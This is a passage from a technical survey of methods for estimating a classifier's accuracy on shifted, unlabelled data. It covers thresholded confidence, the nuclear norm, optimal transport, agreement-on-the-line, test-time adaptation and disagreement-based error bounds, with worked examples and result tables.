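Garg and colleagues analyse a simple two-class model to explain why one threshold can work for many targets. One feature, u, determines the class. Another, v, usually matches the class but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's stamp on its pneumonia X-rays. The classifier relies on both features.

This example uses invented numbers that fit their model. In class 1, u is spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.5 and v is normally +1. In class 0, the signs are reversed. The classifier predicts class 1 if u + 2.5v is positive, and its confidence grows with the distance of this sum from zero. When v matches the class, the sum for class 1 lies between 3 and 7, so the prediction is always right. When v does not match, the sum lies between −2 and 2, so half the predictions are wrong.

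If v fails to match in 20 per cent of the base data, the base error is 10 per cent. ATC puts its threshold at a distance of 1 from zero, because half the mismatched examples, or 10 per cent of the total, lie closer than that. If v fails to match in 60 per cent of the target data, the true error is 30 per cent, and 30 per cent of the examples fall below the threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate in this model is correct, apart from sampling error, for any share of mismatches, provided the classifier gives u a positive weight.

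They also show how ATC can fail. Suppose that v still fails to match in 20 per cent of the target, but u now reaches only 2.5. For class 1, the mismatched sums lie between −2 and 0, so all these predictions are wrong and accuracy is 80 per cent. Only half of these predictions fall below the threshold, so ATC still estimates 90 per cent and misses the whole drop. If the change were milder, with u reaching 3.5, ATC's estimate would still be correct.

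Importance weighting can also work in this model, because the accuracy at each confidence level can be measured on base data. In the simulation, it recovered the true accuracy with more than five equal-width bins, but failed with 100 bins that each held the same number of examples.

ATC assumes that confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers stay in balance, just as regression assumes that its slope stays the same. In this model, a line fitted to DoC would also be exact as long as only the share of mismatches changed, because accuracy and average confidence both change in proportion to that share. ATC's advantage is that it doesn't need the labelled sets used to fit the line. When u reaches only 2.5, both methods fail. With a standard sigmoid for the confidence, the line predicts an accuracy drop of about one point instead of ten.

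### Later tests of ATC

In newer comparisons, ATC still performs well on ImageNet but isn't the best everywhere. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, tested it on text and graphs as well as images, and found it much worse than DoC on several datasets. The table shows their results alongside those of two 2026 comparisons that earlier sections used for DoC. All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points, without regression.

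| Test | Data | DoC | ATC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10.1 | 4.69 | 1.27 |
| | ImageNet-V2 | 2.68 | 0.75 |
| | Amazon reviews, first group | 2.16 | 5.90 |
| | Office-31, objects in three domains | 34.47 | 41.55 |
| | Citation network, over time | 3.67 | 25.31 |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Average of 18 groups | 12.70 | 8.45 |
| | ImageNet, natural | 6.28 | 2.45 |
| | CIFAR-10, corruptions | 14.16 | 14.11 |
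| | Digits | 1.96 | 10.27 |
| Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues | Three tasks with unbalanced classes | 10.40 | 4.38 |

Garg and colleagues reported the reverse for digits, with ATC off by 2.4 points and DoC by 14.6. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a small convolutional network instead of a fully connected one and included networks saved at different stages of training, which may account for some of the difference. Results for Amazon reviews show a similar reversal. A user therefore can't choose between the two estimators just by looking up which did better on similar data.

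One weakness of ATC is that it uses a single threshold for all classes. Liu and colleagues plotted a classifier's outputs on photographs of birds and found that mistakes persisted at much higher confidence in one class than in the other. In tests by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, using a separate threshold for each predicted class lowered ATC's error from 4.38 to 3.50, and adding separate temperatures lowered it to 2.93. But when the target contained only the two rarest of ten classes, correcting each class separately reduced the error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Under such an extreme label shift, every image predicted as a common class is a mistake, so the accuracy of those predictions on base data is little help in estimating their accuracy on the target.

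Liu and colleagues' method, ALSA, uses no threshold. It places reference points among the logits of the base data, and each point raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct. Its error stayed below 10 points on every dataset they tried, including 7.8 on Office-31. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, though, ATC was more accurate, with an error of 3.9 against ALSA's 6.6. ALSA assumes that predictions with similar logits are right equally often on base and target data, so it too fails if that relation changes.

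Another way around the limits of unlabelled data is to use outside knowledge. Li, Zhao and colleagues blend the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a model trained on a very broad set of captioned images, and measure how well the classifier agrees with the blend. They then apply an ATC-style threshold to this agreement. CLIP can supply information about the target's labels that neither the base data nor the unlabelled images contain. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, against 8.45 for ATC. But replacing CLIP with random predictions gave an error of 8.10, still slightly better than ATC, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of the improvement. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.32.

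The citation network provides the best argument for keeping the regression. ATC's estimates for a model called GraphSAGE were off by about 25 points there, but across the years they had a correlation of 0.98 with the true accuracies. Since the estimates were mainly on the wrong scale, a line fitted on a few labelled years could have removed most of the error, and a user can fit a regression to ATC instead of DoC. This would not have corrected the estimates for every model, since the correlation was only 0.55 for another design, the graph attention network.

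## Measures on the whole set of predictions: nuclear norm and optimal transport

Average confidence treats every prediction separately, so it can stay high when a classifier starts putting nearly everything into a few classes. In the earlier two-class example, where all the data move in the same direction, a move of 4 units makes the classifier assign about 99 per cent of inputs to one class, although only half belong to it. Average confidence rises slightly, but the lopsided class totals would have revealed the problem.

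Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, use "dispersity" to mean how evenly predictions spread over the classes. They suggest that shifted images often form a few clusters in feature space, so the classifier predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. As a first check, they counted how many images each of four ImageNet networks assigned to each class and computed the entropy of the counts, which is highest when the counts are equal. Across the 95 corrupted datasets of ImageNet-C, this entropy had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy for every network, even though it does not use the networks' confidence.

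### The nuclear norm

To combine confidence and dispersity in one number, Deng and colleagues stack the target predictions in a matrix P, with one row of class probabilities for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. They then add up the matrix's singular values σᵢ. These measure how strongly the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions, so if all the rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero. The sum is the nuclear norm, and dividing it by its largest possible value puts it on a scale that ends at 1:

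$$N = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\min(n, k) \cdot n}}$$

The table uses examples with four predictions over two classes. If the predictions are certain and evenly spread between the classes, the rows of P are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). If they are certain and all in one class, every row is (1, 0). The table also gives both cases with a confidence of 0.8.

| Four predictions | Average confidence | Singular values | N |
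|---|---|---|---|
| Two in each class, certain | 1.0 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1.00 |
| All in one class, certain | 1.0 | 2.00 and 0 | 0.71 |
| Two in each class, less certain | 0.8 | 1.41 and 0.85 | 0.80 |
| All in one class, less certain | 0.8 | 1.65 and 0 | 0.58 |

The classifier that always predicts the same class with certainty scores lower than the one that is less confident but predicts both classes. Average confidence ranks them in the opposite order.

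When every prediction is certain and there are at least as many images as classes, the singular values are the square roots of the number of images assigned to each class. A model that spreads its predictions evenly over only 250 of 1,000 classes then has N = 0.5, even though every prediction is certain.

N is not itself an accuracy. It still needs fitting sets and a line to turn it into one, as the Fréchet distance does.

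### Fits on corrupted images

Deng and colleagues tested the norm on three tasks. They used six networks for ImageNet, half of them transformers, and three each for CIFAR-10 and CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Each task had 95 corrupted test sets, made with 19 corruptions at five strengths. For each network, they fitted a line relating accuracy to the norm on these sets, then plotted natural shifts, such as sketches or bird paintings, to see how close they fell to the line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, averaged over networks.

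| Task | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.920 | 0.990 |
| Birds | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.989 |

On ImageNet, the typical distance from the line is about 14 per cent of the spread in accuracy for the nuclear norm and 28 per cent for average thresholded confidence (ATC). Difference of confidences (DoC) and average confidence score alike because, for a single network, they differ only by constants and a sign. (They would match exactly if Deng and colleagues had not stretched the axes near 0 and 1 before fitting.)

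The large gap on birds comes mostly from one network, ResNet-101, where ATC has an R² of 0.351 and the nuclear norm 0.987. Over the other two bird networks, ATC averages 0.916. So part of the norm's advantage is that it avoids occasional failures. On BEiT, one of the ImageNet transformers, the two measures hardly differ, at 0.985 and 0.988.

Dispersity seems to matter more than the particular formula. Deng and colleagues also tried mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is higher when the predictions are spread evenly across classes and when each one is confident. Its average rank correlation with accuracy on birds was 0.995, close to the nuclear norm's 0.997, while average entropy alone reached 0.885.

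These figures describe how well a line fits the corrupted sets. Deng and colleagues report no errors in percentage points and no comparison with the Fréchet distance, so their results cannot show how much better an accuracy estimate would be. For natural shifts they give only plots, and they contradict themselves about ObjectNet, a dataset of objects photographed from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. In the main text they describe it as very close to the line for the nuclear norm, but in the appendix they call it "always off the linear line" and attribute this to confident mistakes that leave the norm high. That explanation makes sense, since confident mistakes scattered over many classes can produce the same high norm as correct predictions.

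They also divided all logits by a temperature of 0.4 before the softmax, which helped every method they compared. This raises confidence, unlike the usual correction for overconfidence. In the first section's three-class example, it would raise the confidence from 0.67 to 0.92. This does no harm in a regression as long as the user applies the same temperature to the fitting sets and the target.

### Targets with unbalanced classes

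Evenly spread predictions are a sign of high accuracy only if the true classes are evenly spread too. A perfect classifier shown only pictures of cats would put them all in one class, and its nuclear norm would be as low as that of a classifier that had collapsed to predicting one class for every input.

Deng and colleagues tested milder imbalance by removing images from ImageNet-C so that class sizes decreased gradually, and compared the results with a line fitted on balanced sets. The norm remained reliable when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as large as the most common one. At ratios of 0.2 and below it became unreliable, and ATC was more stable. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, the formula for N gives a perfect, fully confident classifier a value of 1 on balanced classes, about 0.99 at a ratio of 0.4, and about 0.95 at a ratio of 0.1.

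Their attempted correction estimates the class frequencies from the predictions and then divides the norm by a smaller maximum. At a ratio of 0.1 with 1,000 classes, this raises N by about 4 per cent, which is roughly the amount the perfect classifier lost. The correction improved the fit, but its formula uses a constant, 80, that they chose by experiment, and there is no evidence that this value would suit another dataset.

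### A different norm and a different normalisation

*MANO* (2024) replaces the nuclear norm with one that adds up powers of the individual probabilities. This norm ignores which column each probability is in, so predictions spread evenly across the classes score the same as equally confident predictions of a single class. The norm is therefore no longer sensitive to predictions collapsing onto one class, but class imbalance also no longer lowers the score of a good classifier.

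*MANO* also changes how logits become probabilities, because the softmax exaggerates large logits, which does harm when the model is badly calibrated. Its procedure, softrun, picks a normalisation function for each dataset by comparing a score with a preset number η. The paper lists the choice of η as a weakness. The table gives R² with and without softrun for two collections of pictures in several styles.

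| Measure | PACS, without | PACS, with | Office-Home, without | Office-Home, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.692 | 0.826 |
| MANO | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.929 | 0.926 |

On PACS, the softrun normalisation accounts for nearly all the improvement, and the nuclear norm benefits from it as much as the new norm does. On Office-Home, the new norm is better with or without softrun. Without softrun, the nuclear norm's R² is far below the value of about 0.98 that Deng and colleagues found on their own tasks. Like the nuclear norm, MANO's score needs a fitted line to convert it to an accuracy.

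### Matching predictions to the base classes

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, need no fitted line, because they assume that each class is as common in the target as in the base data. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Their estimator, confidence optimal transport (COT), works as follows:

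1. Take the model's class probabilities for n target images, and n labels in the proportions of the base data.
2. Set the cost of giving an image the label y at 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to that class.
3. Find the matching of images to labels with the lowest total cost.
4. Take the average cost as the estimated error.

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common in the base data, and the model gives class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on four target images. Average confidence is 0.84, which implies an error of 16 per cent. COT has to label two of the images B, and the total transport cost is lowest if these are the last two. The costs for the four images are then 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average is 0.41, so the estimated error is 41 per cent.

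The same calculation gives average confidence if each image can be assigned to its predicted class. Requiring the class totals to match can only increase the transport cost, so COT's estimated error is never lower than the one from average confidence, which is usually too low.

Even 41 per cent is too low here. If half the images belong to B and the model predicts A every time, at least half its predictions are wrong. In general, the error cannot be less than the mismatch between the predicted and true class frequencies, which Lu and colleagues call pseudo-label shift:

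$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left| \text{predicted share of class } j - \text{true share of class } j \right|$$

They prove that COT's estimate is always at least d/2 if the class frequencies have not changed, and that it can come arbitrarily close to d/2. Under the same assumption, a user can calculate d from the predictions and the base labels, so there is no reason to accept an estimate below d/2.

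COT's estimates are very close to the true error in the two-class example where the data move in one direction. After moves of 2 and 4 units, the true errors are 25.0 and 48.9 per cent, and COT estimates 25.0 and about 48.3. DoC without regression estimates 6.5 and 1.2. However, the example is ideal for COT because the classes stay equally common and the shift moves one class into the region where the model predicts the other.

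### Thresholded costs and results

Badly misclassified datasets still contain many images with a matching cost near zero, and these pull the average down. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried COTT, which sets a threshold on the matching costs of held-out base data, as ATC does on confidence. The estimated error is the share of target images whose cost is above the threshold. Like ATC, COTT needs labelled base data but no fitting sets. COT needs only the base class frequencies, though Lu and colleagues also used labels for temperature scaling. Solving the matching for 10,000 images took them about ten seconds, and they split larger datasets into batches.

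The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, entropy | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 5.97 | 5.38 | 3.15 | 5.41 | 3.33 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.10 | 8.53 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.83 | 8.76 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, natural | 8.50 | 7.43 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.34 | 9.28 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
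| Entity-30, new subtypes | 27.57 | 26.81 | 8.57 | 15.11 | 5.94 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.37 | 30.54 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Tissue images, other hospitals | 9.44 | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Cell images, other batches | 5.21 | 8.44 | 6.86 | 3.25 | 5.82 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.62 | 2.35 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| Toxic comments | 1.54 | 0.96 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT beats average confidence in all eleven rows, and COTT has the lowest error in six. Their largest gains are on corruptions and new subtypes, where Lu and colleagues could keep the classes balanced. Results on natural shifts are mixed. COTT does slightly worse than ATC on CIFAR-10 and reviews, and it is the worst of the five methods on toxic comments.

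The paper also lists results for new subtypes in Entity-13 and Living-17, but the two sets of figures are identical except for COTT's. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the table leaves both out.

### When the class frequencies change

Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's poor result on toxic comments to a change in class frequencies, which made it overestimate the error. As an extreme example, suppose half the patients in the base data have pneumonia, against 10 per cent at the new hospital, and the classifier diagnoses all of them correctly with full confidence. COT has to relabel 40 per cent of the X-rays as pneumonia, at a transport cost of 1 each, so it estimates an error of 40 per cent when the true error is zero.

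COT can also underestimate the error, which is more dangerous. Suppose 10 per cent of base patients and half of the new ones have pneumonia, but the classifier confidently finds it in only 10 per cent of the new patients. Its predictions then match the class proportions in the base data, so COT estimates an error near zero, although at least 40 per cent of the diagnoses are wrong.

COT's estimate can be wrong even under covariate shift, because changing how often each kind of input occurs normally changes the class frequencies too. In the previous section's example, shadows on X-rays became rarer but were as likely as before to indicate pneumonia, and the share of patients with pneumonia fell from 50 to 35 per cent. COT would have estimated an error of 27.5 per cent, when the true error was 17 per cent. Its estimate would also have been five percentage points too high on the base data, because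 the classifier predicts pneumonia for 60 per cent of base patients and only 50 per cent have it.

Small changes in class frequencies harm the estimates less. Lu and colleagues redrew their balanced test sets with randomly altered class frequencies. With ten classes, this typically changes a class's share from 10 per cent to between about 6 and 14 per cent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COTT's error rose from 1.70 to 4.00 points, which is worse than ATC's 3.13, while COT's rose only from 2.17 to 2.76. Either COT or COTT still had the lowest error in 12 of the 13 tests, but a user without labels cannot tell which of the two to trust.

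### A radar over changing seas

The most striking results for this approach come from detectors that look for ships and buoys in radar echoes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* uses recordings from a radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast, made over four days in November 2022. Waves also reflect radar, and these unwanted echoes, called clutter, change with the sea. The recordings form 71 groups, taken at hourly intervals in conditions from fairly calm to rough. The experimenters trained eight detectors, each on one group, and tested each detector on the other 70, which gives 560 estimates. The paper's estimators, POT and TPOT, have the same formulas as COT and COTT.

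The error of average confidence grew as the detector's predicted class frequencies moved further from the true ones. POT's error showed no such trend and mostly stayed below 10 points. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with clutter counted as one of the classes.

| Classes | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, entropy | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 31.45 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
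| 3 | 35.81 | 32.50 | 28.79 | 4.67 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 33.74 | 29.09 | 7.94 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 35.11 | 31.41 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

These are balanced errors. The experimenters grouped the tests into ranges of the detector's true error rate, averaged the estimation errors within each range, and then averaged across the ranges. Rare but severe failures therefore count as much as the many mild cases, which makes the confidence methods look worse than they would under an ordinary average. This weighting is sensible for deciding when to retrain a detector, because that decision depends on the severe failures.

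The recordings probably suit the transport method unusually well. Two of the targets are fixed buoys and a third is simulated and added to the data by the experimenters, so the mix of classes may have changed little from hour to hour, as the paper assumes. A harbour radar that detects three ships one hour and thirty the next would violate this assumption, and the study does not test such a case.

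A detector could also confuse classes without changing their totals. If buoys and cargo ships were equally common, and the detector called every buoy a cargo ship and every cargo ship a buoy, POT would not detect the error, a limitation the radar study acknowledges. The nuclear norm would not detect it either, because swapping two columns of the prediction matrix leaves every singular value unchanged.

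## Disagreement between models as the measure

A second radar detector could reveal the swapped buoys and cargo ships that don't show up in class totals. Unless it made the same mistake, it would disagree with the first detector on all of them, and counting disagreements takes no labels. The best-known estimator based on disagreement uses the line across models from the first section, where each point is a model plotted by its base and target accuracy.

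### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For many pairs of datasets, they plotted each model's accuracy on one dataset against its accuracy on the other. The points often lay almost exactly on a straight line, especially after a probit transform of both accuracies.

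The probit transform is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution function used earlier. It turns an accuracy of 50 per cent into 0, 84.1 per cent into 1 and 97.7 per cent into 2. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so the step from 50 to 69.1 per cent becomes as long as the one from 93.3 to 97.7. The table gives R² after the transform.

| Base data | Target data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
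| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, longer training, more training data and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

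Such a line can arise in the earlier example of two normally distributed classes, extended to many features. A linear classifier's accuracy is then Φ(m/s), where m is the distance from a class centre to the threshold and s is the spread, both measured in the direction the classifier uses. If the shift multiplies all the distances by α and all the spreads by γ, it multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ. With α/γ = 0.8, an accuracy of 97.7 per cent falls to 94.5 per cent, and one of 84.1 per cent falls to 78.8 per cent.

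A shift that widens the spread of the data by a larger factor in some directions than in others breaks the linear relation between accuracy before and after the shift, because two classifiers with the same original accuracy may rely on different directions. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

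The line fails badly on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the target data come from a hospital not included in training. Models with 95 per cent base accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent.

Fitting such a line takes target labels, as the first section explained, and so does checking that the points form a line at all.

### Agreement on the line

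*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs for which two models predict the same class. Each point is a pair of models, plotted by their agreement on base data and on target data. When the accuracies formed a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. On ImageNet-V2, for example, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. When the accuracies did not form a line, as on the tissue images, the agreements did not either (R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement).

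No one has a general explanation for why the agreement line matches the accuracy line. The match held only for neural networks. With random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers, the two lines had different slopes and intercepts. In the simplified networks that Lee and colleagues analysed, the slopes match but the intercepts may not.

The resulting estimator, ALine, has a simple version, ALine-S:

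1. Take several networks trained on the base data and measure each one's base accuracy.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on held-out base data and on the target.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a line by least squares, giving a slope a and an intercept b.
4. Put each network's probit base accuracy through this line, and convert the result back to an accuracy.

Suppose networks A, B and C have base accuracies of 94, 91 and 87 per cent.

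| Pair | Agreement on base | Agreement on target | Probit, base | Probit, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92% | 82% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| A and C | 88% | 77% | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| B and C | 84% | 72% | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The fitted line has a = 0.81 and b = −0.22. The probit of network A's base accuracy is 1.55, which the line maps to 1.04, an estimated accuracy of 85 per cent. The estimates for B and C are 81 and 76 per cent.

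The second version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreements on the target. Write Acc and Agr for accuracy and agreement, with subscripts B and T for base and target. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, then for any pair h and h′

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(Acc_T(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(Acc_T(h'))\right] = \Phi^{-1}(Agr_T) + a\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(Acc_B(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(Acc_B(h'))\right] - \Phi^{-1}(Agr_B)\right)$$

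Every term on the right can be measured without target labels. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks give three equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. With more networks, least squares gives the best fit. In the example, the estimates change by less than half a point because the three pairs already lie close to the line.

### Errors, and a warning sign

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. DoC is the version without regression, and in the last column, the agreement itself is the accuracy estimate.

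| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Cell images, other batches | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
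| Tissue images, other hospitals | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs, other cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

ALine-D is only slightly more accurate than average thresholded confidence (ATC) on most of the shifts where the line holds. It is more useful for weak networks, whose accuracy ATC often estimates poorly. On the last two shifts, where the line doesn't hold, ALine-D's errors are around five points. Baek and colleagues write that it still outperforms earlier methods there, but on the wildlife photographs plain average confidence had an error of 4.46 points.

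The bigger advantage of ALine is that users can check from the unlabelled data whether the agreements form a line, and distrust the estimates if they don't. None of the confidence methods offers such a check. But the estimates can still be wrong when the agreements do form a line. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreements formed an almost perfect line, with an R² of 0.996, but its slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for the accuracy line. For a network with 95 per cent base accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6 per cent accuracy on the target and the accuracy line predicts 83.6 per cent. That four-point difference is about the size of ALine's error on this dataset.

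The limit that Garg and colleagues proved also applies to any check based on agreement between models, because that agreement is the same whichever labels are true.

A buyer with one classifier can't compute agreement, but the developer could supply copies of the network saved during training. Baek and colleagues treated such copies of a single network as separate models. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

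### Adapting the model first

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that test-time adaptation restores the lines on some of the shifts that break them. This technique adjusts a trained network using unlabelled target data. One simple method replaces the feature averages and spreads stored in the network's normalisation layers with those of the target data. Another, TENT, also adjusts these layers to lower the entropy of the predictions.

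On the tissue images, TENT raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. The table shows the estimation errors, in percentage points, before and after TENT.

| Target data | ALine-D, before | ALine-D, after | ATC, before | ATC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 5.87 | 0.77 | 8.31 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 7.22 | 0.88 | 5.05 | 6.60 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 5.95 | 4.57 | 3.95 | 5.98 |
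| Tissue images | 13.46 | 2.27 | 14.91 | 3.00 |
| Wildlife photographs | 2.82 | 2.96 | 7.12 | 5.44 |

ATC improved almost as much as ALine-D on the tissue images, so the stronger line can't be the whole reason there. TENT also cut the networks' error rate on these images from 34 to 14 per cent, which may have made them easier to assess by any method. (ALine-D's error of 13.46 before adaptation is more than twice the 5.47 that Baek and colleagues reported on the same collection with other networks.)

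Kim and colleagues' explanation fits the Gaussian case above. They compared the features of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images class by class, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two means point in the same direction or two covariances have the same shape. TENT raised the similarity from 0.69 to 0.99 for the means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. The remaining shift was mostly a change of scale, which preserves the line. The slope predicted from the changes in scale was 0.75, and the observed slope was 0.78.

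All these estimates apply to the adapted network. They are no help to someone who has to leave the model as it is.

### When better models do worse

The accuracy line can also slope downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks pretrained on the tissue images, each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher base accuracy had lower target accuracy. The pattern was even clearer among classifiers they had trained to rely on different features. They also found downward slopes, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

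Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the falling trend because of the models they compared. When the team kept only the models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical streak, with similar base accuracies and widely varying target accuracies. Because the falling trend appeared between stages of training, there is reason for caution about running ALine on saved copies of one network.

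Such a trend can arise when a feature helps on base data and misleads on the target. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in 95 per cent of base photographs, but in only 20 per cent of target photographs. A network that relies more on the background does better on the base data and worse on the target. Two networks that rely almost entirely on the background will agree on almost every photograph in both datasets. Their agreement barely falls, so ALine would estimate a target accuracy near 95 per cent when the true figure is near 20. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that agreement-based prediction would "systematically overestimate" performance where such spurious correlations are present.

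Mislabelled training data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that label noise together with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation between base and target accuracy negative, probably because a model can fit wrong labels only by putting weight on features unrelated to the class. Class imbalance is a further complication, because a model can score well by neglecting rare classes. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data containing text, therefore also plots the macro F1 score, which weights every class equally.

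### Fine-tuned foundation models

ALine needs networks that make different mistakes. These are harder to get from foundation models, which are pretrained on very broad data and need only light fine-tuning for a particular task. Several fine-tuned copies of one model may make nearly the same predictions. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tried three ways to make the copies differ: starting the last layer from different random weights, shuffling the training data, and training on different subsets of it.

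Only the random starting weights reliably gave matching lines. With the other two, the copies agreed too often on the target, so the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal and the accuracy estimates would be too high. For CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 15 per cent of the true accuracy with random starting weights, 37 per cent with shuffled data and 36 per cent with subsets. (These are relative errors: an estimate of 44 per cent for a true accuracy of 40 is off by 10 per cent.)

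With varied copies, ALine-S had a relative error of 12 per cent on product photographs from Office-Home, compared with 84 per cent for ATC. ATC did better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 3 per cent compared with 8 per cent for ALine-S. The comparison excludes shifts where the agreements had an R² of 0.95 or less, because a careful user of ALine would exclude them too.

After fine-tuning for question answering, language models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fell on one line, so a user could mix models from different families. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, which is a common way to use large language models. Later work on language models still has to allow for the link between base and target performance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses regression to remove the effect of base performance before testing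 whether models that do well on one shifted test set also do well on another.

### Training a second model to disagree

ALine uses the disagreement that ordinary training produces, while other estimators train extra models to expose the classifier's mistakes. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021), Jiefeng Chen and colleagues begin with an ensemble trained on labelled base data. They find the target inputs where the ensemble's majority vote differs from the classifier's prediction, add those inputs to the training data with the majority's label, and retrain the ensemble. After several rounds, they estimate the classifier's accuracy as the share of target inputs on which it and the ensemble still agree.

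This also identifies individual inputs that the classifier probably got wrong, which a single accuracy figure can't do. But the ensemble can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the classifier, and training an ensemble to check one model takes a lot of compute.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, by Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), gives an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. Their method, DIS², trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on base data and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the rate at which the two models disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on base data.

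The reasoning is short. A classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labels, so the rise in error under the shift is exactly its discrepancy with the true labels. Nobody can measure that without target labels. But if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{target error} \le \text{base error} + \Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n_B + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_B\,n_T}}$$

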